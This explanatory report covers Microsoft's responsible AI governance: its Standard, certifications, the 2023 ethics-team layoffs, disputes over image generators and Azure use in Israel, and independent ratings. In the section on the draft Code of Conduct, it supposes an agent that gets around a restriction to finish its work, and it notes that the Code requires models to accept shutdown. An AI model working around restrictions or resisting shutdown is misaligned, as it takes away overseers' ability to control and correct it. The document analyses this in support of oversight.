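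The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers, and has separate requirements for models, platform services and applications. The Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers through its own websites and products. Teams must assess and monitor the application, reduce the risks of their particular use, inform users, and document the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead. Deployments in a restricted category "cannot proceed", a firmer rule than most in the 2022 text.

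The Developer Chapter separates core requirements, which always apply, from scenario requirements, which apply to cases such as agents or the most advanced models. *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) gives the example of systems with the most significant cyber capabilities, which face some of Microsoft's strictest measures. The split should make the rules easier to update, since Microsoft can add a scenario without rewriting the rest.

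The new Sensitive Interactions Policy, one set of scenario requirements, covers open-ended conversation, memory and personalization across sessions, which together can lead a user to treat a chatbot as a friend or partner. Teams must use techniques that prevent the system from behaving as if it were human, and set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement. The policy also requires stronger protection for young people. Version 2 had nothing this specific; its closest goal, on disclosure, requires teams to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, which does little for users who become attached despite knowing this.

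Microsoft does not appear to have published the full text of the redesigned Standard. In November 2026 its principles web page still directed readers to "The Microsoft Responsible AI Standard", with no version number. Outsiders can't tell whether the new rules keep A3.7, or whether a missed target still leads only to a plan. Microsoft was more open in 2022, when anyone could read each requirement.

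In one of the report's case studies, a team reviewed more than 2,000 test images by hand before releasing MAI-Image-2, a model that generates images, and found "only a very small number" that were potentially harmful. Microsoft gives neither the number nor the limit that the team had set. In another case study, the team that runs a customer support agent on Microsoft's websites halts deployment if automated test results fall short of its quality bars, which Microsoft does not publish either. A5.7 and T1.6 contain no such automatic stop, but this example shows that one is workable for at least some products.

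Microsoft now publishes more documentation for customers. Between January 2026 and the report's publication, it released 20 new "cards" describing the capabilities, limitations and safeguards of applications and platform services. The cards extend a standard format to applications, for which version 2 of the Standard did not require a Transparency Note. Microsoft's website still describes Transparency Notes as part of the Standard.

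### What the ISO certification covers

Certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI, provides some outside checking. Microsoft lists nine certified products: Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft Foundry, Security Copilot, Copilot Studio, GitHub Copilot, Dragon Copilot, a version of Dragon Copilot for radiologists, and Copilot Health. The list includes many of the company's main AI products, but not Azure Face or the models Microsoft builds itself.

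ISO 42001 is a standard for management systems, so an auditor checks whether a company has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. A certificate is therefore useful evidence that Microsoft has working procedures for these nine products, but it does not show that a product meets a particular error rate. The speech team in the example could pass such an audit with its six-point gap if it had followed and documented its process.

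### The draft code for Microsoft's own models

In September 2026 Microsoft published Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* and opened a public consultation on it. The Standard governs what teams do, while the Code describes how the models built by Microsoft AI, the company's model-building division, should behave. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

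Version 2 of the Standard requires a team to plan how it would turn a feature off and how long that would take, while the Code requires the model not to resist. A team could fully meet the Standard's requirement and still have a model that does not meet the Code, such as an agent that gets around a restriction to complete its work.

The Code is not yet evidence of how Microsoft's models behave, because the company had not used the draft in training at the time of publication. Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, but does not appear to have released one as of early December 2026.

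## What the 2023 layoffs and other outside evidence show

In March 2023 Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team, whose designers, engineers and philosophers helped product teams apply the six principles. Microsoft was adding OpenAI's models to products across the company at the time. The layoffs and two later disputes over Microsoft products are the best outside evidence of what happens when a principle conflicts with a release or a sale.

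### The end of the ethics and society team

At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 employees, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the newsletter article that broke the story. People building a product could not always tell what the Office of Responsible AI's rules meant for their work. A former employee recalled them reading the principles and saying, "I don't know how this applies". The team showed them how the principles applied, and created rules "in areas where there were none". It also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms an AI product could cause and discussed them during development.

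In October 2022 a reorganization cut the team to about seven people. Most of the others moved to different jobs at Microsoft. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, explained the change to the team in a meeting, and Platformer obtained the audio. He said that Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to take OpenAI's latest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider, saying the team had always been concerned with Microsoft's negative effects on society, which the employee called "significant". Montgomery said he probably would not, since "the pressures remain the same". He denied that the team was going away and said it was "evolving", with more of the work to happen inside product teams.

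The remaining employees found it hard to carry out their plans with so few people. On 6 March 2023 they learned on a video call with Montgomery that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all, as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company.

The recording matters because Montgomery was explaining the decision to the people it affected rather than defending it to the press. But the recording is about the October reorganization, and Microsoft may have had other reasons for eliminating the team in March.

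### Bing Image Creator

One of the team's last projects was a memo on Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written prompts. Microsoft launched the tool in a few countries in October 2022, the same month as the reorganization.

Testers had found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, could produce images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team warned that this could harm artists, and that artists' complaints could damage Microsoft's brand. It thought few artists had probably agreed to let anyone train a model on their work. It also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of their images. If the system had replicated someone's work, the team wrote, it was "ethically suspect" to suggest that the person who typed the prompt owned the result.

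The team listed several safeguards, including blocking prompts that named living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work for sale when someone searched for their name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither of these before the launch. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had prompted further work by its responsible AI team.

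Both accounts could be true, since the team had proposed other safeguards. But Microsoft did not say what it had changed, so its reply is hard to check. Any user could easily have confirmed a block on artists' names.

The case also shows why the team's work was hard to replace with written rules. An artist whose style a model copies is neither a user of the system nor the subject of its decisions, and none of the 17 goals in the 2022 Responsible AI Standard deals with creators' rights. Of the six principles, accountability comes closest to covering those rights. A product team could list artists in its Impact Assessment as people the system affects, but the Standard offers little guidance on what to do for them.

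Microsoft has since partly addressed consent with new controls, described in its 2024 transparency report, that let web publishers limit how it uses content from their sites. These controls do little for a painter whose pictures appear on other people's sites. Bing Image Creator now includes MAI-Image-2, one of Microsoft's own models. In a 2026 case study, Microsoft listed explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks that the model's developers had focused on, but did not list the imitation of living artists.

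### Two readings of the layoffs

Critics thought the layoffs cut the link between the principles and product design. Current and former employees told Platformer that Microsoft no longer had a dedicated team to make that connection, and one said the decision had "exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk". Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, wrote that it was easy to see the decision as the removal of "bothersome friction" during a race to release AI. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft had embedded ethical principles across the organization when she visited several years earlier, but she thought this was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team in the center.

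Microsoft answered that responsibility had moved into the product teams and that its total investment had grown. Natasha Crampton, the head of the Office of Responsible AI, gave the fullest version of this answer in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). She wrote that in 2022 the company had invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, which supplies models such as GPT-4 to customers, and had moved members of the ethics and society team into user research and design teams. It then wound down the rest of that team, affecting seven people. She argued that no single team or discipline could meet the company's objectives, and said Microsoft had modeled its new structure on how it handles privacy, security and accessibility.

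Crampton's argument is reasonable. Seven people could not advise every product team at Microsoft, and a specialist who works on a product every day can raise a problem earlier than a visiting adviser can. The argument also fits part of what Montgomery told the team in October. But these specialists, like the champions, may find it hard to delay a release that their own managers want. The old team was not very independent either, since it belonged to the AI organization that was under pressure to ship.

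The two sides disagree mainly about whether the work continued. Crampton did not say how many of the people Microsoft moved were still helping designers apply the principles, or who would write future memos like the one on Bing Image Creator.

### How many people work on responsible AI

Crampton wrote in May 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time and the rest as a core part of a wider job. A year later Microsoft reported more than 400 people, over half of them full-time. Full-time staff had therefore risen from 129 to more than 200, while the number of people with part-time duties had probably fallen a little. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that the added members included existing employees as well as new hires.

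These figures support Microsoft's claim that its total investment grew, but the growth was not obviously in the kind of work the ethics and society team had done. Microsoft said it had added champions in its engineering groups and full-time staff for central infrastructure, red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) and assessing whether products were ready to launch. Champions can help with early design decisions, but red teamers and launch reviewers do most of their work after there is something to test.

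The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, assumed in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) that the 400 people did the work of 300 full-time employees, and compared that number with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft. On those numbers, at most 4 percent of the company's AI workforce worked on responsible AI. The figure is rough because the 300 is a guess and the two counts may define AI work differently.

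The governance chapters of Microsoft's 2025 and 2026 transparency reports describe roles and training but give no new headcount. In 2026 Microsoft wrote that it had invested more in members of its responsible AI community who build custom systems for customers, introduced role-specific training, and updated its whistleblower policy to address AI concerns.

Microsoft as a whole has been shrinking. ABC News' *Microsoft is laying off 4,800 workers* (2026) reported that the company cut 2.1 percent of its workforce in July, and Deutscher's *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees amid AI investments* (2026) reported that it made the buyout offer in October. Microsoft does not appear to have disclosed how many responsible AI staff the layoffs or the buyouts affected.

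### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

In December 2023 Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, warned the company about violent and sexual images from Copilot Designer, another image generator based on DALL-E. He spent three months trying to get the problem addressed. Windows Central reported that in March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission.

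One of Jones's greatest concerns was that the tool added harmful content to harmless requests. He gave the prompt "car accident" as an example, according to the Boston television station WHDH. The images he collected included women kneeling in their underwear beside a crashed car. CNBC also produced similar images with the tool.

Jones wrote that he had "repeatedly urged" Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards, but the company had refused, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. He wanted Microsoft to add disclosures to the product, and he criticized the company for marketing it as safe, including for children. He had also alleged that Microsoft's lawyers blocked his earlier attempts to tell the public about weaknesses in DALL-E 3. According to Fortune (2024), Microsoft responded that it had recommended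 he use its "robust internal reporting channels".

After the complaint became public, Microsoft began blocking some of the prompt terms that had produced offensive images, including "pro-choice" and "pro-life", according to GZERO Media. The timing suggests that outside pressure brought this change, although Microsoft may already have been working on it. Blocking terms was only a partial remedy because it can't do much about harmless prompts, such as "car accident", that still lead the model to produce harmful images.

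The main principle at stake was reliability and safety, though Jones's requests for disclosure also concerned transparency. The sexualized images of women come close to what goal F3 of the Standard covers, stereotyping and demeaning outputs, but teams do not have to set a limit for that goal before release. Microsoft therefore never had to say how many such images would be too many, and Jones could only collect examples. With a published limit, they could at least have argued over whether the tool exceeded it.

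### The Israeli military's use of Azure

The other dispute concerned a customer's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. According to a summary by SC Media, the Associated Press reported in 2025 that Israel's Ministry of Defense had used Azure to store intelligence, translate communications and support AI systems tied to airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft employees also raised concerns, and the company reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

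On 6 August The Guardian published more specific allegations, based on an investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call. It reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had used Azure for a surveillance system. According to Amnesty International's summary of the findings, the system collected, stored and analyzed millions of civilian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

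On 25 September, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting. Some of this evidence concerned the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

Smith based the decision on privacy, but privacy also limited the review. He wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and that it does not read its customers' content in this type of investigation. The reviewers therefore examined financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the files the ministry had stored. Smith thanked The Guardian because some of its sources had information "we could not access". Microsoft would face the same difficulty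 with almost any cloud customer, because it can ask about a planned use before signing a contract but may later depend on outsiders to learn that the customer has broken the terms.

Outside pressure brought about this change. Microsoft's first review had found no breach of its terms by the same customer, and the company opened the second because of a newspaper report. Still, it counts in Microsoft's favor that within two months it cut off services to a government customer and confirmed part of an embarrassing story.

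The decision probably had less effect on the surveillance. Israeli officials told the press that Unit 8200 had expected the move and backed up its data, according to Lawfare. Microsoft also continued to supply the ministry with other services.

In May 2026 Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, was leaving after an investigation into the unit's work with the ministry. Microsoft placed the unit under its French management. That month the digital rights group EFF complained that Microsoft had not fully disclosed its findings or explained exactly which services it had suspended. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, does not identify the services or mention Haimovich.

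In the summary, Microsoft promised to improve its review of national security work before signing contracts, reexamine what should trigger extra checks in conflict zones, and look more closely at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. According to The Decoder (2026), The Guardian had reported that investigators examined whether Israeli employees felt their loyalties were divided between Microsoft and the military. Employees can now use a channel called Trusted Technology Review to report concerns anonymously about how technology is developed or used.

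### Independent ratings

Researchers have scored Microsoft by name in at least two recent studies, using very different criteria. In 2023 Microsoft and other companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a rubric to score what the companies had publicly done about those commitments. Scores ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. Microsoft was among the six highest-scoring companies, which all scored at least 60 percent.

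That is a good result, but the commitments were often vague and nobody had set up a way to monitor them. The researchers found that what companies had actually done remained "highly uncertain based on public information". A score based on public evidence may also favor companies that publish a lot, as Microsoft does.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) were much stricter in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They assessed 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Microsoft first published its policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, in February 2025. It covers model capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety. The researchers drew up 65 weighted criteria for how companies identify, analyze, treat and govern risk, basing them partly on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

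Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent, so Microsoft did poorly by this standard wherever it fell in the range. It received 25 percent on having a dedicated executive risk officer, because its framework mentions a similar role without describing it in detail. The median on that criterion was zero. The benchmark is demanding, because even a company that adopted every competitor's best practice would have scored only 54 percent.

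Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in companies' documents, which may differ from what the companies do, and acknowledged that scoring involves judgment. Their subject, catastrophic risk, is also narrower than the six principles, so a company could score well and still sell speech recognition that works badly for Black customers. Microsoft updated its framework in early 2026, after the study, to clarify how it tracks risks such as loss of control and to disclose more about its testing, but said the changes did not reflect shifts in operational policy.

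The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), one of the broader ratings, does not grade Microsoft, although the company builds general-purpose models of its own. In July the index graded nine companies on subjects including current harms, governance and information sharing. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.
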